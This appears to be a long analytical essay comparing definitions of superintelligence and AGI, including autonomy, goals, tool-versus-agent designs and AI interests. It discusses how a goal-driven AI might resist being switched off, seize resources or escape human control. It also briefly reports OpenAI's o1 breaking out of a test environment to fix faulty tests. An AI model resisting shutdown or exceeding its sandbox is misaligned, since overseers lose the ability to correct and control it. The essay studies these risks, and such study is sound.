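The rest of the world would not speed up along with a fast mind. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, imagines leafing through a telephone directory with a superfast mind and hands that still turn the pages at the normal rate. A drug trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years if a superfast mind ran it. Bostrom expects a fast mind to prefer digital work for this reason. Wilks also objects that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks them intelligent, but this does not apply to Bostrom's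 definition, which speeds up a complete human-level intellect and not just its arithmetic.

A speed superintelligence meets the general definition only if performance is judged partly by time taken. It would beat everyone at almost any task that requires thought and has a deadline, but a person with unlimited time could eventually produce anything it could, although that might take thousands of years.

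A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth with a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them living at the same time.

Adding more researchers may not help so much. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of this chapter, estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If so, the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total number of advances. The commenter blamed poor organisation, which a superintelligence might avoid. Another commenter, a physicist, thought that earlier researchers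 had already made the easy discoveries. In that case, MegaEarth's geniuses would run into the same problem sooner.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between people and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Such a mind could solve problems that no number of ordinary people could solve together, much as an office full of hack writers could not produce *In Search of Lost Time*. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear "superintelligence", but it is the hardest form to measure. Bostrom admits that the concept is unclear because nobody has met such a mind.

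Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two. Wilks finds this odd because the quality of AI has improved through better theories, better algorithms and greater capacity, not through faster processors alone. But Bostrom claims that a superintelligence would do research, and researchers who think 10,000 times faster would presumably find better theories sooner.

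### A chess engine, a company and humanity

A chess engine does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because it surpasses people in only one domain. Bostrom allows restricted uses of the term, such as "engineering superintelligence" for an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human engineers. A strong chess engine could likewise be called a "chess superintelligence".

A large company is a harder case. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that neither companies nor the scientific community could qualify, because they are not intellects and they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. His example was that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This example does not rule out companies, since a customer can telephone one and talk with an employee. If employees' abilities count as the company's, the company can do whatever its most able employee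 can do, and it can also design an airliner, which no individual could.

Even so, a company does not greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, because at many tasks a large staff is hardly better than its best member. A thousand chess players who vote on each move might well lose to the strongest of them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than a person could protect their own gum. Any extra intelligence the company applies to the theft went into its procedures months or years earlier.

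Bostrom's 2014 definition of collective superintelligence also excludes companies, but for a different reason. A collective superintelligence must outperform every current cognitive system by a wide margin. Those systems include large companies, so no existing company can qualify, however well it performs.

Humanity as a whole fails to qualify for the same reason, which is that Bostrom ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century. He accepts that people today may be approaching collective superintelligence by Pleistocene standards, because the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since then.

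Bostrom's general definition is less definite, because "the cognitive performance of humans" could refer to individuals or to everyone together. If it refers to individuals, only the word "intellect" excludes humanity as a whole, which greatly exceeds any individual in physics, medicine and most other fields. If it refers to everyone together, humanity is excluded because it cannot exceed itself, and a machine would have to surpass the entire species. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom's graph marks a "human baseline", the ability of one representative adult with access to modern information and technology, and a "civilization baseline", the combined ability of all humanity. He reserves "strong superintelligence" for systems vastly above the civilization baseline.

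The difference matters for worries about losing control, because a machine that could outwit any one person might still lose a conflict with billions of people who have banks, police forces and armies. Anyone who predicts that people would be powerless therefore has to assume a machine that meets the higher standard, or explain how a machine that meets only the lower one would reach it, for example through Good's intelligence explosion.

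### What the argument for danger adds

None of Bostrom's definitions mentions a superintelligence's goals or requires it to have any. *Architectural Wisdom* says the same of most definitions of AGI. A system could surpass everyone in every field and do nothing but answer questions. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous therefore needs additional premises, which Bostrom's paperclip maximiser illustrates.

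Suppose a superintelligent system's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It cooperates with people while it depends on them for steel and electricity. It places no value on its own survival, but it would make fewer paperclips if its operators switched it off, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to acquire more metal, more factories and better technology. Once it is powerful enough, it turns the whole Earth into paperclips, including the people, and it could do this without hating anyone. Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that human beings might be threats and are "certainly" physical resources.

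The first premise is that the system has final goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says it is not obvious that a sufficiently capable system must have them. But he expects people to build systems that pursue goals, because a system that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labour.

The orthogonality thesis explains how such an intelligent system could have such a foolish goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how easily designers could give a system whatever goal they liked. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human values.

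*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because intelligence and values evolved together. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence includes values from the start. Bostrom could accept this, since he expects intelligent aliens that evolved to care about food, injury and their offspring, but argues that a machine need not have evolved. The objection is more convincing as a claim about likelihood. If the training that makes a system capable also gives it recognisable values, nobody may ever build a paperclip maximiser, even though one is possible.

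Bostrom's last premise is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples are staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Stuart Russell illustrates the first of these with a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

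Even a modest final goal can have this effect. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check its count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would keep going if getting resources took no effort and it had nothing better to do. Bostrom also gives exceptions. Extra resources may not be worth pursuing for an agent with weak technology or strong rivals, and software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy.

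Tarsney tests the thesis mathematically. He represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by choosing them at random, without favouring any outcome, and asks what the agent would probably do. Suppose it must choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets it choose between B and C. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the second door is better two times in three. If the second door offers 99 outcomes, it is better 99 times in 100. Agents with random goals tend to prefer having more options, which is roughly what Tarsney means by power.

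Tarsney also proves that nobody can rank all of an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. If one door offers A or B and the other offers C or D, counting the outcomes doesn't help predict which door the agent will choose. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much, except about agents that have a good chance of gaining almost total power. Developers also don't choose goals at random, so we can infer little from the result about a system whose developers gave it the goals they wanted. The argument for danger therefore also requires that giving a system the intended goals is hard, or at least that success is hard to confirm before the system is in use. Tarsney is unsure whether this is true.

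### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon are willing to accept both the claim of a loss of control and the orthogonality thesis, as long as "intelligence" has a different sense in each. The two senses differ because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as surpassing people in virtually all domains of interest. These include ethics, so a superintelligence should be better than people at judging goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis covers only skill at finding means to a given goal.

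Müller and Cannon illustrate their point with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game Go. According to the standard argument, it could work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why its insight would stop there. A program that considers only moves on the board is harmless, but they think one that can consider the rest of the world should also be able to consider whether winning is worth it.

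*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* had already made a broader version of the charge, arguing that Bostrom's book uses three notions of intelligence. In the intelligence explosion, intelligence is a single quantity that can grow. The superpowers Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence require the whole range of human abilities, while the goal of making paperclips is plausible only if intelligence means skill at prediction and planning.

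Häggström (2021) gives the best reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, arguing that skill at achieving goals is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could reflect on its final goal and consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better one. But its only standard for comparing the two is the number of paperclips, and switching would usually lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. This also answers Wilks, who asked why a superintelligence would not change its goals as people do.

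Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips. The maximiser changes its final goal for the sake of paperclips.

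One of Müller and Cannon's examples fits this reply better than it fits their objection. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to follow orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general thinks more broadly than the soldier, but she changes only an instrumental goal and still wants to win the war.

Häggström's reasoning could fail if objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts them too. He admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the three claims were true. Even if they are true, people might not be safe, because the moral truth might not favour their survival.

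Bostrom argued in 2012 that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them. This is a good defence of the orthogonality thesis, because Bostrom defines intelligence there as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. The argument is less convincing when applied to superintelligence as he defined it in 2014, which must greatly outperform humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Ethics interests nearly everyone, so an intellect that could not understand morality would meet that definition only if ethics were among the few exceptions that "virtually all" permits.

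Häggström's reply therefore saves the argument, but only by dropping the requirement that the system outperform humans in virtually all domains. The system needs to be much better than people at planning, research, persuasion and whatever else would help it escape control, but it need not be better at ethics or poetry. This makes the argument more plausible and extends it to systems that no one would call superintelligent. In the forum thread *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a reader makes a smaller correction. Müller and Cannon write in their first premise that a superintelligence "would be" out of human control, whereas most people who worry about this think only that it could be. The weaker claim is still enough to conclude that there is a risk.

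### Definitions written for bans, bills and products

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it, and a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem. Danger is not part of this definition. They argue separately that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one. But "steering" implies steering towards something, so the definition assumes that the system has goals. Arbital, for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, is more explicit about this. Its entry on superintelligence says that calling something superintelligent will usually imply that it has all the properties of an advanced agent.

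The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. The sentence they endorsed doesn't define superintelligence, but the introduction describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This description includes nothing about danger, obedience or goals. Safety is instead a condition for lifting the ban, so the ban would cover a system even if its developers believed it was harmless.

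That makes the statement's aim clear, but the threshold is high for a safety rule. A system that outperformed everyone at 80 per cent of cognitive tasks, including the design of pathogens, would fall below it. The ban also covers development, so somebody would have to apply it before there was a finished system to test. Press reports loosened the definition further. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without mentioning tasks.

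Three weeks before the statement appeared, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. To count as artificial superintelligence under the bill, an AI must meet three conditions. It must enable software or a device to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives. It must match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains. It must also have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, posing grave risks to humanity. An AI that could easily be changed to meet all three conditions also counts.

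This definition sets a lower standard of ability than Bostrom's, since a system need only match people in most domains, which many writers would call AGI. But it also makes autonomy and danger part of the definition. A system that surpassed everyone at everything but could not modify itself would not be a superintelligence under the bill. A developer could also argue that its system did not meet the definition because it was safe, which is what the evaluators would have to find out. This flaw would be serious in a ban but matters less here because, according to BillTrack50's summary, the programme would examine AI systems' capabilities and potential for autonomous behaviour as well as the risk that they were approaching superintelligence. A database that collected the bill's text in February 2026 listed it as proposed but not enacted.

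Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can. Like a capable employee, it can work by itself for days or weeks on a task that people give it, asking for clarification when necessary. Millions of copies could run at once, each at ten or more times human speed, and Amodei calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This combines Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking every year. The system has a good deal of autonomy in how it works, but it serves the people who assign its tasks. A system with the same abilities that would only work on tasks it chose itself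 would fit the description less well.

In a public letter in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described "personal superintelligence" as an AI that knows its user well, understands the user's goals and helps to achieve them. This definition is almost entirely about serving the user. It sets no minimum level of ability, so a fairly ordinary assistant could meet it by knowing its user well enough. It also takes the user's goals as given. Two neighbours in a dispute over a fence could each have an AI working to defeat the other, and both systems would meet the definition.

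Microsoft's definition of "humanist superintelligence" requires obedience as well as ability. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs the company's AI division, introduced the term in November 2025 to describe highly advanced AI that always serves people, within limits and without a high degree of autonomy. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not require it to be docile. A Microsoft system that escaped control would no longer be a humanist superintelligence, even if it kept all its abilities, so the term describes what the company hopes to build and is not evidence that it can. Suleyman's preference for systems that specialise in one field, such as medicine, offers more practical protection, because a system that knows only medicine has fewer ways to resist its operators. But such a system would not surpass people in virtually all domains, so Bostrom would call it a "medical superintelligence"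 rather than simply a superintelligence.

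## Autonomy and interests in the definitions

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill counts an AI system as a superintelligence only if it can work autonomously for long periods, whereas Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" must not have a high degree of autonomy. These definitions may conflict less than they seem to, because "autonomous" can mean several things, and someone can want a system to have one kind of autonomy but fear another.

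### Four claims in one word

Suppose a bakery uses an AI system to keep it supplied with flour. If the system places the orders and nobody checks them, it works without step-by-step supervision. If it notices the mill often delivers late and decides to find another supplier, it also chooses its own instrumental goals. If it concludes that the town eats too much bread and starts letting the flour stock shrink, it has revised its final goal. If closing the bakery would be bad for the system itself, as well as for the baker, the system has interests.

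Something can have one of these properties without another: working unsupervised, making choices and having interests. A timer switch can work unsupervised for years without choosing anything. A newborn baby has interests, though it can do hardly anything unsupervised.

The OECD and the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 define autonomy differently. According to *Defining AI Agents*, the OECD treats it as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. The ISO/IEC definition, as quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), is stricter and requires that a system can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. A program that orders twenty sacks of flour every Monday is autonomous under the OECD definition but not under the ISO/IEC one.

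A system can score high for working alone without deciding anything. A fixed script, for example, rarely needs help because somebody made all its choices in advance. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets minimum autonomy scores for its levels of AI, up to "Full AGI". Fixed scripts, at the lowest level, need at least 0.95 on their own workflows, while agents based on language models, one level up, need only 0.5 on limited tasks.

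AI systems that do scientific research can have different degrees of freedom in choosing their goals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system that picks and runs experiments to answer a question people have set. A more autonomous system forms its own subsidiary questions within a field people have chosen, and the most autonomous system identifies important problems for itself. Even that system might have a fixed final goal, such as increasing knowledge, and treat each problem as a means to it.

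Writers on AGI disagree about whether its final goal should come from people. In *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), the "ultimate" AGI improves itself without human help, but towards a goal somebody has given it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) instead puts AGI beside humans at the top of its scale, as an agent that acts on intrinsic motivation.

The best-known definitions say much more about supervision than about final goals or interests:

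| Definition | Works unsupervised | Chooses instrumental goals | Chooses final goals | Has interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Required | Implied by much of the work | Open | Open |
| Legg and Hutter | Required | Open | Excluded | Open |
| Morris and colleagues | Open | Partly required | Open | Open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Open | Partly required | Open | Open |
| Bostrom (2014) | Open | Partly required | Open | Open |
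| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Required | Implied by "broad objectives" | Open | Open |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Required | Required | Fits poorly | Open |

"Partly required" means that the system must be able to make plans or choose methods when asked, but need not act on them. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the final goals come from the environment.

Some organisations use "AGI" both for systems defined by their performance and for autonomous agents. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adopts a definition close to OpenAI's but stresses measurable performance "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". Another RAND study compares the economics of a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI does their work by itself. The agents in the second world represent the possible arrival of AGI.

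### DeepMind's levels of autonomy

Google DeepMind's grid of AGI levels leaves autonomy out. Morris and colleagues put it on a scale of its own, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work. The last column below gives the abilities that they think are likely to make each arrangement workable, using the grades from the grid. ("Exceptional" is their newer name for the 99th-percentile grade.)

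| Level | Who does what | Example | Ability likely to be needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Both work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
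| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some subtasks | Advancing science with AI | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still decide which level to use. Morris and colleagues compare this with a car that can drive itself anywhere. Its owner might turn the automation off to teach a learner, to enjoy driving, or because heavy snow has blocked the sensors. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and never let it act autonomously, or give it more freedom in some jobs than in others.

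*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also separates autonomy from ability. It keeps the agent, its model, its tools and the request the same and changes only the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, by contrast, a system moves up by performing more tasks without oversight, as *Defining AI Agents* describes it, so its autonomy increases with its ability.

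Whether autonomy depends on deployment or ability matters for any definition that requires it. If it depends on deployment, a model that falls short of AGI under OpenAI's charter could become AGI just because someone turned off the setting that made it ask before acting. A better reading of the charter would require the system to be able to work unsupervised, whether or not anyone lets it. Autonomy would then be the ability to stay reliable for a long time without correction, which people can test before they remove supervision.

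DeepMind's scale also does not fully separate a system's qualities from how much people supervise it. Morris and colleagues write that a system at the "Agent" level can behave as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when needed. A careless company could remove all supervision from a system that lacked these qualities, and it is unclear which level that system would be at.

An AI at a higher level of the scale does not necessarily have more say over goals. Only the "Collaborator" description has the AI helping to set them. A personal assistant at the "Agent" level could book flights, move meetings and negotiate with the airline, all to serve its user's goals.

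### Whether AGI has to be an agent

If a system could be AGI without acting in the world, autonomy would be a feature people add to AGI rather than part of what AGI is. Researchers have proposed several designs for such systems.

The simplest kind of AI system only answers questions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes an early description by Holden Karnofsky, who defined "transformative AI". Karnofsky imagined an agent and a tool that both work out which action would best achieve some result. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores several routes and shows the driver the best one. If she dislikes it, the program has no goal that would be served by tricking her into taking it.

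A question-answering system could do very well under a definition based on ability. It could earn nearly every point on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, though presumably not the one for moving a mouse pointer. It would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because someone else would have to act on every answer.

Such a system is not automatically safe. A person who asks for a plan may not notice a serious drawback that the summary leaves out, and will probably check less carefully after a hundred good answers. *Tools want to become agents* points out another difficulty. The best plan for reaching a goal uses all the resources available to the person who asked, including the AI itself, so an honest answer may be to let the AI carry out the plan.

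In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a collection of specialised AI services instead of a single general mind. One service translates, another designs aircraft, and others interpret what customers want or test new products. The most important services develop new ones. Drexler argues that AI research consists of tasks that people do, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research too. The collection could then supply almost any ability on demand, and Drexler says "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means much the same as "general" in AGI.

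Translation is his example of a service that could be superintelligent and harmless. A translator would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job ends once it has turned one text into another. Developers who trained it to be both good and efficient would leave it no spare computing time for anything else.

Drexler's scheme does include agents, as one kind of product. He admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that work closely together might begin to behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to, and anyone with access to them could use them to build a dangerous agent on purpose. He expects people will eventually build general agents unless somebody prevents them, and hopes that by then the services will be good enough to help control the agents.

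Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree: intelligence, "affordances" (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program that plays to win is goal-directed, but one that only estimates each player's chance of winning is not. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most of the danger.

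Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and very few ways to act on the world. One part of it proposes explanations of what people have observed, giving more weight to simple ones that fit the evidence. Another part uses those explanations to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and a proposed action has an 80 per cent chance of causing harm according to one and no chance according to the other. The system should report the average, 40 per cent, instead of relying on one explanation. People could then use the system to check the plans of other AI systems and block those that seem too risky.

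Even a forecast can affect the world. If the system predicted an election result, the prediction might change how people voted, and a system that had learned to exploit this could choose self-fulfilling predictions. The proposed remedy is to ask the system what would happen if its answer had no effect.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, developed the idea further in July 2026 with a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals. The main reason, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is that training rewards the system for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence and never for the consequences of its answers. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agents that people might build around the predictor. LawZero is now working on such agents itself.

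A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent without much difficulty by repeatedly asking it what an agent with some goal would do next, having ordinary software carry out the answer, and telling Scientist AI the result. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility and propose using more copies of the system as a safeguard. Whether there is an agent therefore depends on the software and people around the model as well as the model itself, so examining only the model might not reveal one.

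Whether Scientist AI could be AGI depends on what one thinks scientists do. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* also takes the scientist as its model, and defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It concludes that AGI needs autonomy, agency and motives, because a scientist has to balance exploring the unknown against using what she already knows. Scientist AI can propose hypotheses and help to design experiments, but someone else has to decide which questions are worth an experiment. Most definitions based on ability would still count it as AGI.

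### The reply that useful work rewards agency

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI designs with agency will outcompete designs without it, even if designs without it are possible. People seldom want advice for its own sake. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach a place and would usually be glad to have someone else drive.

Keeping a person involved also limits speed. If an AI system takes fifty minutes over a task and a person takes ten to approve the result, the job takes an hour. Even if the system were infinitely fast, approval would still take ten minutes, so the job could never be done more than six times as fast. The person may eventually make the results worse, too. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans at first improved on the program's choices. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human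 errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The essay adds that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run, while a pure tool has to work with whatever it gets. The essay also argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can restrict itself to giving advice. This last argument is less convincing about safety, because an agent can hold back at the right times only if it has learned when acting would be a mistake.

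The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the stronger claim that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, whatever its makers intend (*Aren't AIs just tools?*). One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix some faulty tests. AI companies also want agents because their customers do.

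Drexler would answer that customers pay for services. Military and economic competition reward whoever has the best designs, translations or medical care, and he thinks neither requires a machine that directs itself. Bengio and colleagues are less optimistic. They accept that competition favours more autonomous systems and think only global coordination could stop this. Such coordination, they think, would be easier if safer designs offered many of the same benefits.

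The reply is strong, but it supports only some kinds of autonomy. A courier company would pay extra for a system that works unsupervised and finds its own way round a closed bridge, but nothing for one that decides the parcels should go to somebody else. Commercial pressure therefore favours systems that work unsupervised and choose their own instrumental goals, but works against systems that choose their own final goals. In Bostrom's argument, the paperclip maximiser is dangerous even though, like the useful courier system, it keeps its assigned goal and chooses only the means.

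Microsoft's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft in September 2026, also restricts how a model may pursue its task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model has to accept being shut down, and it has to leave a job unfinished if the only way to finish is to get around a rule. A model could work alone all day and still comply, because the code permits autonomy as long as it gives way to human control when the two conflict. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide its development work from 2027.

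Most measures of useful work would penalise a model for following this code. If eight tasks in a hundred can only be completed by breaking a rule, a model that follows the code can score at most 92 per cent, while one that breaks it could score 100 per cent and appear closer to AGI. A benchmark could avoid this by counting justified refusals as successes, but its designers would first have to decide which refusals were justified.

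### Systems that choose their own ends

In the philosophical sense, even a system that works alone for years may not be autonomous. Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that the word should keep its original Greek meaning of giving oneself the law, so a fully autonomous agent would decide for itself what its final goal is. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) instead ranks agents as more autonomous when users give less input and developers write less of the code that determines what happens. A system could therefore reach the top of that scale while still pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

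The usual view is that a rational machine would keep its final goal and so never become autonomous in this sense. Häggström takes this view of the paperclip maximiser. Totschnig objects that it treats a goal as a fixed component, separate from the agent's beliefs. He argues that an agent can have a goal only in terms of its understanding of the world, which a general intelligence will keep revising.

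Suppose people build a system to keep a forest healthy, and it takes this to mean preventing fires. Later it learns that some trees release their seeds only after a fire, and that the forest was once grassland. It then has to decide what a healthy forest is, or whether there should be a forest at all, and the original instruction may not contain the answer. Even "paperclip" could need a clearer definition once someone asks whether a plastic one counts, or one too small to hold paper.

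This is a good reason to doubt that final goals will stay exactly as their designers meant them. It is a weaker reason to expect machines to become autonomous in the philosophical sense, because working out what an instruction means is different from rejecting it. Like a judge interpreting a law, the forest system interprets its instruction but has not questioned why it should care about forests.

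One test of AGI does require a system to generate its own tasks. *The Tong Test* (Peng et al., 2024), named after a Chinese word for "general", proposes placing an AI in a simulated world with objects and people and looking for five features. The AI should handle an unlimited variety of tasks, generate tasks for itself, have values that agree with human ones, understand cause and effect, and have a body, which may be virtual.

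The requirement that a system generate its own tasks explains why it must also have values. A household robot might enter a kitchen, without instructions, where a glass has broken, a pan is smoking and a toddler is heading for the glass. It can think of dozens of possible tasks, such as sorting the cutlery, but it needs some sense of what matters to see that the toddler comes first. A robot that only obeyed instructions would wait for one, however skilled it was. Scientist AI would also wait, so it would do badly on this test.

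Yet the Tong test requires much less autonomy than Totschnig describes. The robot chooses its tasks, but only as means to values that its examiners want it to share. If it decided on reflection that cutlery came first, it would show more autonomy in Totschnig's sense but fail the test. Peng and colleagues want a machine that needs no orders because it already has the right values, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues imagined one that could dispute which values are right.

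### Why goals and usefulness do not show interests

None of the definitions in the table requires a system to have interests. Morris and colleagues explicitly leave consciousness and sentience (the ability to have feelings) out of their definition because they define AGI by what a system can do rather than by the processes inside it.

Having a goal does not imply having interests. People may infer one from the other because the two go together in animals. A fox, for example, hunts for food and suffers if it doesn't find any. A chess program has a goal only in the sense that it selects moves that tend to lead to a win, and it does not follow that losing is bad for the program. Similarly, a guided missile steers towards its target even though hitting it destroys the missile.

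Resistance to being switched off is weak evidence that an AI system has interests. The paperclip maximiser would resist because it could make more paperclips by staying on, even if it could not be harmed. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are also weak evidence, because it learned to write from people, who often describe their feelings.

Some philosophers hold that a life goes well when its owner gets what she wants. On this view, a system that wanted things would have interests, and achieving its goals would be good for it. The question is then whether the system wants anything. Karnofsky thought it a category error to say that his tool AI wants something. In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent's "goal" is a high total of the numbers it receives, and a thermostat could have a goal in roughly that sense.

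Usefulness is even weaker evidence of interests, because it depends on what a system does for somebody else. A farmer could value a horse and a tractor for the same work, but only the horse can be hungry or in pain, and it still has interests when it is too old to work. A definition of AGI based on economically valuable work would therefore not distinguish a machine that suffered from one that did not, if both did the same work.

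None of this shows that AI systems lack interests. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. Either might be enough for their welfare to matter morally. A robustly agentic system would act on beliefs and desires, and perhaps reflect on them, which is much more than a chess program does. Long, Sebo and colleagues do not claim that any existing system has interests, but they recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for relevant features and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

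If robust agency matters in this way, then systems that meet definitions requiring more autonomy are also more likely to have interests. A machine that examined its own final goals, as Totschnig describes, would be much more likely to have them than Google Maps. But a system designed without agency might still have interests. Long, Sebo and colleagues treat consciousness as a separate route to moral importance, and nobody has shown that a system must pursue goals to be conscious.

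### Tools, trading partners and persons

Joanna Bryson, who disliked the term AGI from the beginning, thinks people should keep the question from ever arising by building machines to which they owe nothing. They can do this because they design robots and determine, directly or indirectly, what goals the robots have. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) argues that robots should be servants that people own. It argues that treating them as persons would be a mistake, because people would give robots care that other people need, and manufacturers could blame robots for harm the manufacturers had caused.

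Bryson's argument is about what people ought to build, so she does not have to prove that a machine could never have interests. But her argument assumes that people can tell which machines would have interests. A manufacturer can avoid giving a robot a sad face, but if training a system only to work better might also produce consciousness or robust agency, a company could sincerely follow her advice and still build a machine with interests. She would also object to the Tong test, because it makes independent motivation an aim of AI research.

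In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein start from the kind of machine that Bryson wants to avoid. They expect AGIs to pursue high-level goals independently, and they expect some of those goals to conflict with human ones. They treat humans and AGIs rather like rival countries. Suppose leaving each other alone is worth 3 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3.

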